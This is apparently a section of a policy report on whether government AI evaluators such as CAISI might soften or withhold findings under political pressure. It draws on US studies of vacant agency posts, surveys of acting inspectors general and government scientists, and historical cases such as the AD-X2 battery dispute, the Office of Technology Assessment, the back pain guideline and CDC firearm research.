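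Evidence from real workplaces suggests that willingness to speak up can fade. For *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (2023), Story, Lotta and Tavares interviewed 25 civil servants in Brazil's environmental agencies and surveyed another 255 while Bolsonaro was president. Staff at first spoke up against politically appointed managers, but over time fear and silence prevailed. Their jobs were permanent, but the managers could decide where they worked and controlled the offices that handled complaints. The study was not an experiment, so it can't establish how much of the silence the managers caused.

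Researchers could test this more directly by giving AI evaluators identical results from an invented model and asking them to write the headline finding. They could randomly vary whether the developer was American or Chinese and whether the evaluating agency's last director had been dismissed. Independent readers who did not know which version each evaluator had seen could then judge how clearly the headline conveyed the danger.

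## What studies of vacant posts and acting heads find

Researchers cannot randomly assign acting heads to government agencies, so they have compared US agencies whose top posts stayed vacant for different lengths of time. They count a post as vacant whenever no Senate-confirmed official holds it, even if an acting official does the job. These studies measure agencies' performance rather than their candor, and none covers AI evaluators. Evidence about acting inspectors general is more relevant because their reports are often unwelcome.

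### How long an acting official may serve

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 sets the rules for temporary service in more than 1,300 posts that require a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. By default, the first assistant to the vacant post, usually a deputy, takes over. The president can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days.

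An acting official can normally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The limit rises to 300 days if the post is vacant in the first two months of a president's term. The acting official can also stay while the Senate considers a first or second nominee, and for another 210 days after each of those nominations fails. An acting official could therefore serve for as long as 720 days, plus the time the Senate spends considering the two nominees.

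In practice the Senate takes much longer. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) gives the example of Loren Sweatt, who ran the federal workplace safety agency as an acting official for almost three years while President Trump repeatedly nominated someone else.

The Act generally bars nominees from doing the job while they wait for the Senate's vote, with exceptions, including one for some deputies. An acting official who hasn't been nominated can still use the job to compete for the nomination.

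Officials can also get around the time limit by dropping the word "acting" from their title and carrying on with the same work, according to *Amend the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, a fact sheet from the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Actions by someone serving unlawfully have no legal force only if they involve duties that the agency can't lawfully delegate. If GAO finds a violation, it can only write to the agency, the president and Congress.

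The Act covers only Senate-confirmed positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026), so it does not apply to CAISI's director. The department can therefore leave an acting director in place indefinitely. If the Act did apply, Raman's time as acting head would run out in early 2027 unless the president nominated someone. The Act does cover the director of NIST, one level up, and that post was vacant for about 18 months before Raman took it in June 2026.

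### How executives rate agencies with vacant posts

Piper and Lewis used a 2020 survey of political appointees and senior career officials in the federal government. The survey went to 16,232 people, and 1,485 (9.1%) completed it. Respondents rated how effectively their own agency carried out its mission, from 1 to 5. Piper and Lewis averaged the ratings for each of the 77 agencies that had a Senate-confirmed post at the top and at least five respondents.

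They then counted the days each agency lacked a confirmed head between President Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and the start of the survey in June 2020. On average, agencies had no confirmed head for 17 of those 42 months.

Piper and Lewis estimated that an agency with no confirmed head at any point in the period would rate 0.25 to 0.46 points lower than one that always had a confirmed head. Their main result, a drop of about one standard deviation after three to four years, comes from the larger figure. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an agency from the middle of the 77 to about 65th place.

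The smaller figure, about half a standard deviation, came from a comparison that did not adjust for other differences between agencies, and chance could plausibly explain it. The relationship became larger and clearer when Piper and Lewis adjusted for the agency's structure, whether the president had made its work a priority, and how often its leader had changed.

The number of leadership changes had no clear relationship with the ratings. This matters for applying the study to CAISI, because in 2026 CAISI has mainly had frequent leadership changes rather than long vacancies.

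Piper and Lewis also tested why vacancies might do harm, using other survey questions with answers from 0 to 4:

- **Time horizons.** For each year of vacancy, agreement that the agency was investing in its future success fell by about 0.11 points.
- **Morale.** Satisfaction with the agency fell by about 0.12 points a year, but its sense of urgency did not detectably change.
- **Outside support.** Executives reported that political appointees and congressional committees made less effort to get the agency what it needed. The drop was 0.20 points a year for appointees and 0.11 for committees. The estimate for the White House was also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

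Executives were grading their own agencies, which is an obvious weakness. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) avoided this by using a different part of the same survey, in which executives named the three agencies they worked with most and rated those and two others. It adjusted the resulting 4,555 ratings for harsh and generous raters and gave more weight to people who worked closely with the agency.

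Among 125 agencies, those without a confirmed leader for the full 42 months rated about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than those that always had one. The researchers controlled for the president's priorities, the agency's perceived political leaning, its structure, the number of leadership changes and the skill of its workforce under President Obama.

The estimates imply that roughly half of the total drop in ratings occurs in the first year, and that ratings stop falling after about three years. Richardson and colleagues suggest that staff and outside groups may adjust once they stop expecting a confirmed leader. An acting head who expects to stay may also become more willing to take on difficult problems.

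Political bias among the raters doesn't appear to explain the result. Republicans rated agencies under President Trump slightly higher than Democrats did, but the two groups mostly agreed on which agencies were doing well. When the researchers left out nine agencies where the parties clearly disagreed, the estimated effect of vacancies grew slightly.

This second study is also closer to CAISI's position because it includes agencies run by career officials. For these, the researchers counted vacancies in the nearest Senate-confirmed post above the agency, which for CAISI would be the director of NIST. But career officials ran only about a fifth of the agencies, and the effect was slightly larger when these were excluded. A vacancy one level up may therefore matter less than one at the top of the agency.

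### Why a vacancy may not be the cause

These studies found correlations, and an agency's troubles could be causing its vacancies if good candidates avoid it. Piper and Lewis checked whether agencies with less skilled workforces under President Obama had longer vacancies under President Trump. Those agencies did have longer vacancies, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

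Something else could also cause both the vacancy and the low rating. Piper and Lewis calculated that if such a hidden cause accounted for just over 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in both vacancy length and ratings, their estimate would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero. It would have to account for about 26% of that variation to reduce the estimate to zero.

Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, studied vacancies in 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2016 and argued that presidents leave posts empty, or fill them with interim officials, as a strategy. Presidents were more likely to use an interim official when the post had the power to expand policies they favored. An agency may therefore have an acting head because the president wants a great deal from it, rather than because he has neglected it.

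A president who dislikes an agency might leave its top post vacant and also ignore its advice or underfund it. Its ratings would then fall even if the vacancy itself did no harm. Piper and Lewis looked separately at agencies responsible for the president's priorities and agencies with an opposing ideological reputation, and found similar results in both. That makes hostility a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but both groups were small.

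The same problem makes it hard to blame CAISI's silence on its lack of a permanent director. If White House officials wanted to control what CAISI said, that could explain both the reported halt in June 2026 and the later arrangement under an acting head. Appointing a permanent director would then not necessarily restart the public reviews.

### Why a high rating does not mean candor

Neither study measured whether an agency withheld or softened its findings. The executives judged how well agencies carried out their missions, and an agency can do that well while working in secret. The National Security Agency, for example, was among the highest rated in the study by Richardson and colleagues.

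Suppose CAISI tested American models skillfully, briefed the security agencies quickly and published nothing. Executives at those agencies would have good reason to rate it highly, even though a hospital that used one of the models would learn nothing from the tests. If CAISI instead published a finding that embarrassed another department, that department's executives might rate it lower for its candor.

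The results on outside support are more relevant, because an agency with fewer allies has more reason to avoid angering the White House. But Piper and Lewis measured only the loss of support, not how staff responded.

### What acting inspectors general say about their work

Inspectors general have much stronger legal protection than AI evaluators. They have a right to see their department's records, and the department's head must pass their regular reports to Congress unaltered. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons before removing one.

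GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018) pointed out that this notice requirement did not protect acting inspectors general. They are also exempt from the rule that strips acting officials of their authority when the legal time limit expires, so they can run an office for years. The State Department had no permanent inspector general from January 2008 to September 2013. Like an acting head of CAISI, an acting inspector general therefore has no firm limit on time in the post and little protection from dismissal.

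Congress asked GAO to examine long vacancies in inspector general posts. GAO surveyed nine people who had served as acting inspectors general in offices where the post was vacant for more than a year between October 2013 and September 2016. It also surveyed a random sample of 185 employees from ten agencies with such vacancies, and 52 permanent inspectors general. At least 71% of each group replied.

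All nine acting inspectors general said their temporary status had not affected the release of high-risk or high-profile reports. Most employees who gave a view saw no effect either, but almost a quarter thought having an acting head had made it harder to issue such reports. A similar share thought it had delayed reports or made it harder to tackle high-risk subjects. On each question about planning and carrying out work, between 6% and 13% of employees saw a benefit.

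GAO also asked about independence.

| Who answered | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 acting inspectors general | Did your acting status threaten your independence? | 1 | 8 |
| Employees (estimated share) | Is an acting inspector general inherently less independent? | 16% | 52% |
| 49 permanent inspectors general | Is an acting inspector general inherently less independent? | 13 | 30 |
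| 49 permanent inspectors general | Does an acting inspector general appear less independent? | 30 | 13 |

The answers from the acting inspectors general are weak evidence, because anyone who admitted to holding back a damaging report would have been confessing to a serious failure in the job. GAO also did not question four people who met the survey's criteria but had retired or left the government, so the results would miss any of them who had left after a dispute over a report.

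Employees had less reason to protect an acting head's reputation, but their answers are hard to interpret because GAO combined the results from all ten agencies. If almost a quarter of employees saw harm, there may have been a small problem in every office or a serious one in two or three. The survey also measured only opinions about candor, because GAO did not compare the reports that offices issued under acting and permanent heads.

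The written comments suggest that ambition affects an acting inspector general's independence more than the temporary title does. Many of those who doubted the independence of acting inspectors general were thinking of people who wanted the permanent job. One employee recalled an acting head who avoided anything controversial while being considered for nomination. Another said the office got more done under an acting head than under permanent ones because the acting head was not interested in a political appointment.

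Some of the nine had seen the danger themselves. One turned down the permanent job partly to protect their independence, and another repeatedly told the department and Congress that they did not want it.

One employee described a more gradual process, saying, "There are subtle pressures to go along with management." In this person's view, few acting inspectors general set out to abandon their principles, but many ended up doing so. This would be hard to detect in a survey, because they might believe they had remained independent.

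A permanent inspector general suggested that agency heads could delay an appointment to keep more control over the acting official. GAO did not check whether any agency head had done this, but the suggestion resembles Kinane's argument about presidents. Another inspector general proposed making acting inspectors general ineligible for the permanent post. The Commerce Department could adopt the same rule for CAISI without a new law.

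An acting head can also have trouble getting information. About one in six employees thought that having an acting inspector general made it harder to get documents on time, and one of the nine said that department managers had failed several times to disclose relevant information. An AI evaluator with a weak leader might have the same trouble getting information from a developer.

### The accusations against Charles Edwards

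The best-documented case of an acting head accused of softening findings is that of Charles Edwards, a former acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security. A Senate subcommittee led by Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, and Ron Johnson, a Republican, investigated him and released its report in April 2014.

The subcommittee found that Edwards had changed or delayed reports to accommodate senior officials in the department, according to POGO's *Senate Subcommittee Slams Former Acting Homeland Security IG*. It also found that he had a member of his staff work on his doctoral dissertation. It concluded that he had "jeopardized the independence" of his office. Federal News Network reported that Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson read the report and put Edwards on administrative leave.

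The inquiry grew out of a scandal in April 2012, when Secret Service staff hired prostitutes in Cartagena, Colombia. The inspector general's office investigated. *Johnson, McCaskill Release Report on Allegations of Misconduct* (Office of Senator Ron Johnson, 2014) describes how whistleblowers then told Johnson's staff that someone had removed and altered information in the inspector general's report. They alleged that the changes were meant to avoid embarrassing the administration in an election year. Dozens of other allegations about Edwards followed.

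Accounts of the case leave it unclear whether Edwards acted on orders. Senator Johnson said that Edwards had changed and delayed reports "at the direction of" senior officials, which would make this suppression under orders. POGO and Federal News Network both summarized the subcommittee's finding as changes made to "accommodate" those officials, which could also describe self-censorship by an acting head who guessed what they wanted. The law gave Edwards grounds to refuse such an order, so even on Johnson's account he had more choice than CAISI's staff would have if the White House forbade them to publish.

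POGO blamed the temptation to curry favor when seeking a permanent appointment. The case fits that explanation but can't prove it, because nobody knows how Edwards would have behaved if he had not wanted the job. POGO also described him as one of a series of inspectors general whose independence had come into question, and permanent heads can have reasons to please a department too. A Senate subcommittee, not a court, made the findings.

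The case is consistent with GAO's survey, because if one acting head in ten behaved as the subcommittee said Edwards did, most acting heads and most employees would still truthfully report no problem. But the harm could be considerable if that one office was responsible for an important report, and the United States has only one CAISI.

The accusations became public because people inside the office took them to a senator whose subcommittee could investigate. CAISI's staff could do the same. But the law requires inspectors general to keep Congress fully informed of problems, and no statute requires this of CAISI, so legislators would have less reason to expect a report from CAISI and might not notice if someone had changed one.

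## What agencies say under criticism, and what their scientists report

Outsiders can rarely compare an agency's draft with the version it published, so researchers have looked for other signs of muting. Some have examined how agencies respond to public criticism. Others have asked government scientists whether anyone told them to change their work, or whether they changed it themselves out of caution. None of these studies covers AI evaluators, though NIST has prepared a survey that would include CAISI's staff.

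### How Israel's banking regulator answered critics

In a study of strategic silence, Maor and colleagues coded how the Israeli banking regulator responded to opinions expressed publicly about it between 1998 and mid-2009. The regulator tended to ignore criticism where its reputation was strong, as well as criticism about matters outside its jurisdiction. It was more likely to respond to criticism about its core duties if its reputation for them was weak or still developing.

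CAISI's reputation is still developing. If it followed the same pattern, it would defend its testing methods in public but say little about export controls, which other officials decide.

In *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication*, the same three researchers then studied how the regulator responded to criticism from 1996 to 2012. The regulator tended to deny claims that its regulation was excessive. It was more likely to admit a problem when critics called its regulation too lenient, but it mostly blamed someone else. An AI evaluator that missed a dangerous flaw might similarly admit the failure but blame the developer, perhaps correctly, for limiting its access.

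The regulator was therefore defensive, but part of the pattern may arise because some complaints are harder to deny than others. Critics usually call a regulator lenient after something has visibly gone wrong, whereas a complaint about excessive rules is easier to dispute. Journalists may also have influenced the results, because they choose which complaints and answers to print. Maor replies to this second objection that agencies vary their responses by subject and accusation. That suggests they plan what they say, but it doesn't rule out distortion by the press.

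Studies of central banks suggest that even agencies of the same type may respond differently to pressure, some by saying more and others by saying less. Maor cites research finding that the US Federal Reserve focused more on subjects where its reputation was weak or new when it was more worried about having to reverse a policy. But Braun and Düsterhöft's *Noisy Politics, Quiet Technocrats* cites case studies in which central banks used silence to defend themselves against politicization.

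Public statements also reveal little about what an agency does in private. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) describes a study of how offices of the US Securities and Exchange Commission responded to a scandal. The researchers avoided this problem by using data on confidential investigations, which they obtained later through Freedom of Information Act requests. Because the investigations were confidential at the time, any increase in activity was unlikely to be a show for the public, though the agency's leaders could follow the investigations as they happened and Congress could put pressure on those leaders. A similar study of CAISI would compare its internal test records with its published reports.

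### When pressure may have produced a stricter finding

A European dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in food packaging, suggests that the agencies under the most pressure can reach the harshest conclusions, so insecurity does not simply make agencies mute bad news.

*Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) compared how the French food and environmental safety agency, ANSES, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed bisphenol A (BPA). Both agencies had strong scientific staff and faced the same uncertain evidence. In September 2011, ANSES warned that BPA had health effects even at low doses and called for tighter rules. In January 2015, EFSA concluded that BPA posed no health risk at current levels of exposure, including to unborn children.

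Rimkutė argues that the two agencies differed because they feared different critics. In France, 16 campaign groups petitioned for a total ban, and the health ministry and parliament also wanted tougher protection. The National Assembly voted for a ban in October 2011, with only two of the 350 participating members opposed. ANSES risked looking careless about public health if it sounded reassuring.

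Campaigners accused EFSA of being too close to industry, industry attacked the French conclusions, and most EU governments did not join France in seeking a ban. No single group was strong enough to dictate an answer, so EFSA defended itself by emphasizing the quality of its science. It spent almost three years on its review and extended the deadline several times.

Rimkutė used official documents, trade press reports, a public meeting and 13 interviews. Six interviewees were academics, three worked in industry and one worked for a campaign group. Only three worked for a national or European agency, so the study has little direct evidence about what agency staff were thinking.

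Genet (2019) disputed the account on behalf of ANSES in *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, ‘Organizational reputation and risk regulation’*, writing that independent experts had done the work and had not started from a protectionist position. Rimkutė had claimed that ANSES assessed only whether BPA could cause harm, not how likely harm was. Genet answered that a second ANSES report, in March 2013, had estimated people's exposure and the resulting risks.

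Genet, who was defending his own agency, also complained that Rimkutė had relied on a 2011 press file instead of the agency's scientific reports. Rimkutė's reference list supports this complaint, since it includes the press file and the minutes of a joint meeting with EFSA but neither of the full reports. This weakens the claim that pressure changed the science.

Other explanations are possible. The two agencies said they disagreed because they selected and weighed studies differently. Rimkutė treats the choice of method as part of each agency's response to its critics, but acknowledges not having tested alternatives, such as how well each agency was protected from politicians. EFSA had also reached similarly reassuring conclusions in 2006 and 2010, before the ANSES warning, so criticism probably doesn't explain why it thought BPA was safe, though it may explain why EFSA worked so hard on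 its 2015 review.

A strict finding is not necessarily exaggerated. In 2023 EFSA reversed its position and concluded that people's exposure to BPA was a health concern.

Despite these weaknesses, the case shows why an agency that fears its critics may not soften its findings. An agency that wants to please its most powerful audience will exaggerate a danger if that audience wants a warning. CAISI's most powerful audience is the administration, which welcomes evidence of flaws in Chinese models and may be less eager to hear about flaws in American ones. Pressure could therefore make CAISI too harsh on Chinese models and too gentle on American ones. Both would be failures of candor, but someone who only counted CAISI's warnings could wrongly conclude that it was not afraid of criticism.

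### What American government scientists report

Surveys can reach people who know about changes that outsiders never see. *Getting Science Back on Track* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2023) reports the tenth, and apparently the latest, survey of US government scientists in a series the advocacy group began in 2004. In September and October 2022, the group and the University of New Hampshire invited 46,616 scientists at six agencies to take part, and 1,828 (3.9%) did.

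| What scientists reported in 2022 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asked or told them to leave politically contentious words out of scientific work | 26% | 456 |
| They avoided contentious topics or terms without being explicitly told to | 23% | 401 |
| They feared repercussions for advocacy or expressing themselves | 21% | 356 |
| Someone asked or told them to avoid a contentious topic | 16% | 280 |

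Orders and self-censorship were about equally common in these answers. Many scientists may have experienced both, since people who are ordered to drop one phrase can learn to avoid similar ones.

The group had asked about omitted words in 2018 as well, which allows a comparison between President Trump's first term and President Biden's.

| Agency | Told to omit words, 2018 | Told to omit words, 2022 |
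|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 30% | 36% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 37% | 31% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 16% | 21% |
| Agriculture Department research agencies | 23% | 15% |

The share rose at three agencies and fell at three, and the simple average went from 25% in 2018 to 26% in 2022. But more scientists said in 2022 than in 2018 that they could voice concerns about their agency's work without fear of retaliation. If both results are right, fear can decline while managers continue to change what scientists write. A reform that made CAISI's staff feel safer might likewise fail to stop orders from above.

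The comparison is flawed because the question set no time limit, so a scientist who answered "yes" in 2022 might have been remembering an instruction from 2018. The two surveys also reached different people. Judging from the percentages, more than 1,100 scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration answered the question in 2018 and fewer than 400 did in 2022.

Written comments suggest that some of the pressure was recent. One CDC scientist said the Biden White House was still interfering with how the agency explained its decisions on COVID-19 and monkeypox. Before the pandemic, staff had routinely briefed the press when they changed their recommendations, but the scientist said they could no longer do so. That would mean staff were ordered to stay silent under a president whom the Union of Concerned Scientists praised for protecting science.

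*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the 2018 survey in more detail. The survey went to 63,248 email addresses at 16 agencies, including two in the Commerce Department but not NIST. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era* (2018) reported nearly 5,000 responses, or just under 8%. The rate among scientists was probably higher, because some address lists included non-scientists.

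One question was whether scientists had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being explicitly told to. Such avoidance comes close to self-censorship, but a "yes" doesn't establish the motive. A scientist might drop the phrase for fear of punishment, or just to get a useful project funded.

Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service reported more political interference in 2018 than in earlier surveys. Goldman and colleagues did not find similar results at the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration, where scientists associated their leaders with scientific integrity. All four agencies served under the same president, so who runs an agency and whether the White House cares about its subject may matter more than the president's general attitude to science.

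The sponsor has a stake in these results. It campaigns for a law to protect government scientists, and it counted 206 "attacks on science" in Trump's first term, compared with 19 in Obama's eight years. Scientists who shared its concerns may have been more likely to reply. Still, the group published figures showing no overall fall in censorship under Biden, even though they did not support its argument that his reforms were working.

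A report can leave out a word without hiding a result. One that never mentions "climate change" can still give accurate temperatures. But in the hospital example, replacing "hospital" with "certain simulated environments" would hide who was in danger. The survey did not ask whether an omission had changed what readers would conclude.

### The Canadian survey of 2013

The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the country's largest union of scientists and other professionals, hired a polling company to survey federal scientists in June 2013, when Stephen Harper was prime minister. According to PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013), 4,069 of the 15,398 members invited took part, a response rate of 26%.

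The survey asked respondents how often anyone had told them, for non-scientific reasons, "to exclude or alter technical information or your conclusions" in a government document. Six percent answered "often," 18% "sometimes," 19% "rarely" and 32% "never." The question did not apply to the rest.

The union's headline figure of 24% combines "often" and "sometimes" answers, and includes requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments. For requests from managers and political staff alone, the figure was 19%. The question did not cover whether the scientists had complied, so some may have refused and published their original conclusions.

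Other questions measured fear and formal restrictions:

- **Fear.** Eighty-six percent did not believe they could publicly raise concerns about a harmful departmental decision "without fear of censure or retaliation."
- **Restrictions on speech.** Ninety percent said they were not allowed to speak freely to the media about their work. Over the previous five years, managers or public relations staff had stopped 37% from answering a question within their expertise.
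- **Suppression.** Forty-eight percent knew of cases in which their department had withheld information and left a misleading impression.

Fear is a poor measure of altered findings, since 86% of the scientists feared speaking out but only 24% reported regular requests to change their work. The suppression figure also needs caution, because hundreds of scientists could have been thinking of the same few well-known cases.

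Some of the silence came from written rules. Since 2007, Environment Canada had required communications staff to coordinate all interviews with its scientists. A new government could change such rules. In November 2015, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told his science minister to ensure that scientists could "speak freely about their work," according to PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*.

Most of the scientists (61%) accepted some limits on the government sharing scientific findings, for example to protect national security, while 37% thought it should always share them without restriction. AI testers who object to a ban on publishing might similarly agree that some details should stay secret.

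PIPSC represents the people it surveyed and wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, so it had an interest in the results too. Its stated margin of error of 1.6 percentage points does not account for the possibility that aggrieved scientists were more likely to respond.

Because many of the Canadian scientists didn't respond, the true share who had regularly received requests to alter their work could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents had, to about 80%, if all of them had. For self-censorship in the 2022 American survey, the same calculation gives a range from under 1% to 97%. The extremes are implausible, but the ranges are too wide to tell from either survey how common muting is. By comparison, at least 71% of each group replied to GAO's survey about acting inspectors general.

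### Surveys since 2025

The US government has collected less of this information since President Trump returned to office. It cancelled its 2025 survey of federal employees, and a nonprofit, the Partnership for Public Service, ran a replacement. More than 10,000 employees took part, according to Government Executive's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’* (2026). Only 22.5% felt sure they would not suffer for reporting a suspected breach of a law or rule.

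That figure is low, but it covers all kinds of federal employees and concerns breaches of the law. Someone might feel safe reporting a breach but not an unwelcome test result, or the reverse.

In 2025, The Wildlife Society and 13 other organizations sent a questionnaire to tens of thousands of their members in ecology, evolution and marine science, and received nearly 1,400 responses. In their written answers, 48% mentioned being silenced and described pressure to censor their own language in reports, grant proposals and public statements. The society warned that the people hurt most by the new policies may have been more likely to respond, which would raise that figure, and that some government employees may not have responded for fear of retaliation, which would lower it.

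Almost 1,000 members answered a second survey in June 2026 and again reported restrictions on speech, chilling effects and censorship of scientific terms (American Society of Naturalists, *2026 July Survey*, 2026). Both surveys included university scientists, who may fear losing a grant rather than a government job, so the results don't show how common self-censorship is inside agencies.

The survey most relevant to CAISI is one that NIST (2025) prepared for its own staff in August 2025. It asks whether scientists are protected from "intimidation or coercion to alter scientific data or findings," whether staff can express scientific opinions about NIST's work without fear of retaliation, whether managers support colleagues who take controversial but defensible positions, and whether NIST releases staff members' work on time.

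NIST said it would post summary results on its website, but none appear to be public. Even if NIST posts them, they may reveal little about CAISI. The questionnaire asks about job grade, education and years of service but not which part of NIST someone works in, so nobody could separate the answers of CAISI's small staff from those of their thousands of colleagues. Adding that question might make AI testers easier to identify and less willing to answer honestly. An outside body could reduce that risk by collecting the answers and giving NIST only the totals.

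## Agencies attacked for their findings

In six American cases, officials produced an unwelcome finding and faced a threat to their jobs or budgets, and records or later testimony show what they did next. Case histories like these can identify the finding and trace what happened to the agency. Surveys can count scientists who say they held something back, but they rarely provide those details.

### A battery additive at the Bureau of Standards

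In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder that was supposed to revive worn-out car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had condemned similar additives since 1925. Its staff tested AD-X2, found it was a mixture of two common salts, and reported in 1950 and 1951 that such mixtures did nothing for a battery. Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 during 1951, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official history.

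Ritchie had his distributors complain to Congress, and 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the bureau in the second half of 1951. Allen Astin became acting director that autumn, during this campaign. In December, still under an acting head, the bureau repeated its earlier finding, telling the Post Office that AD-X2 had no benefit. In May 1952, shortly before he got the permanent post, Astin arranged a blind test based on a procedure Ritchie had proposed. Only Astin knew which batteries contained the powder, and the powder again made no difference.

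The danger grew when President Eisenhower took office in January 1953. His Commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had been a director of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. On February 24 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail as fraudulent, but suspended the order three days later at Weeks's request. On March 4 an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the bureau to stop giving the public information about battery additives, and on March 24 he asked Astin to resign. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place."

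The staff obeyed the order but did not change their conclusion. The department told the bureau's head of publications to burn every copy of its main circular on additives, then settled for having them locked away. The head of the photographic laboratory copied the underlying data so that it would survive. In June Astin spent about eight hours telling skeptical senators that customers' praise proved nothing without a comparison group.

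By then scientists had organized. *Science under Fire* (Martin 2025) counts more than 12 organizations that condemned the dismissal. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to quit. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to arrange this unless Astin stayed for the time being. On April 17, the day before the resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to let Astin stay temporarily, and he fully reinstated him in August. In October the academy's committee praised the bureau's testing and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit." Astin remained director until 1969.

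The scientists saved the director's job, but as far as NIST's historian could tell, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing the battery reports. The Post Office canceled its fraud order, the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against Ritchie in 1956, and the bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. In *Political currents*, Martin (2025) calls the outcome a political and institutional victory, because Astin's supporters won without persuading the politicians that the powder was useless.

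### Missile defense and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. In 1984 the office published a study of President Reagan's proposed missile shield by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect defense was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Experts from the missile defense program and a government weapons laboratory also questioned the study's accuracy.

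John Gibbons, director of the Office of Technology Assessment, asked three outside analysts to review the office's study of missile defense. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and the office stood by it. The Heritage Foundation objected that the reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defense. Four years later, Senator Jesse Helms still called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted."

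The office had tried to stay out of political fights. Its staff described options for Congress without recommending any. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, Congress ended its funding anyway. The office closed on September 29, 1995 (Houghton, *In Memoriam*, 1995). Its budget that year was about $21 million.

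The missile study was probably not the main reason the office was closed, since that happened eleven years later. Opponents said that other agencies did the same work, and some legislators complained that reports arrived after they had already decided. The new majority also wanted to shrink the government. But some Republicans thought the office gave liberal policies a scientific justification, and the missile dispute must have strengthened that belief.

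Congress never repealed the law that created the office. An agency's name and duties can stay in law for decades with no money for staff to carry them out, which limits what a law alone could do for CAISI.

### The back pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, founded in 1989, studied which medical treatments worked. On December 8, 1994, it released a guideline on acute low back pain. *Why the AMA Rejected the AHCPR Low Back Guidelines* (Wilk, 1997) reports that a panel of 23 experts wrote the guideline with help from more than 100 outside reviewers. The panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment, and Medicare might have used that conclusion to limit payments to surgeons.

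An association of back surgeons then tried to get the agency defunded, according to a history quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*. Richard Deyo, a member of the panel, described a "well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress." This was dangerous for the agency because the new Republican majority was looking for programs to cut. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* recounts that the agency was nearly eliminated in the 1995 budget fight.

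In April 1996, sixteen months after releasing the guideline, the agency announced that it would stop developing guidelines. A planned headache guideline never appeared, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery*. The agency turned to summarizing evidence that other organizations could use to write their own advice. It survived with a smaller budget, and Congress renamed it in 1999.

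The agency stopped issuing publications that told doctors what to do, though it did not retract its findings about back pain. Without such publications, its later findings were easier to ignore. There was also a scientific argument for stopping. Deyo said that the back pain guideline had become obsolete within 18 months, partly because it took so long to publish. But Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD* reported that he blamed the letter-writing campaign for the end of the program.

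### Firearm research at the CDC

In a 1993 study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues found that homicide in the home was almost three times as likely in households with a gun, after allowing for other risks. The National Rifle Association then campaigned against what it called "anti-gun propaganda" at the CDC's injury center, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*.

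ASIS International's *A Dearth of Gun Data* (2016) recounts that the House first tried to defund the CDC's entire injury-prevention center, which had a budget of $46 million. When that failed, Congress in 1996 cut $2.6 million, the amount the center had spent on firearm studies the year before. It also barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control." This rule, named the Dickey amendment after its sponsor, did not forbid research. The cut was less than 6% of the center's budget, and Congress later restored the money but earmarked it for studies of brain injuries.

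The CDC continued to fund some firearm studies for a short time, according to PolitiFact. Mark Rosenberg, the center's director, lost his job in 1999, and funding for gun research then collapsed. Rosenberg took the amendment as a warning: "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." In a later statement to Good Morning America, the CDC blamed a lack of dedicated money. Fear and lack of money would have had the same effect, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

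Researchers never carried out the studies that might have produced unwelcome results, so nobody had to suppress any. An AI evaluator could likewise avoid trouble by choosing not to test a particular model or danger.

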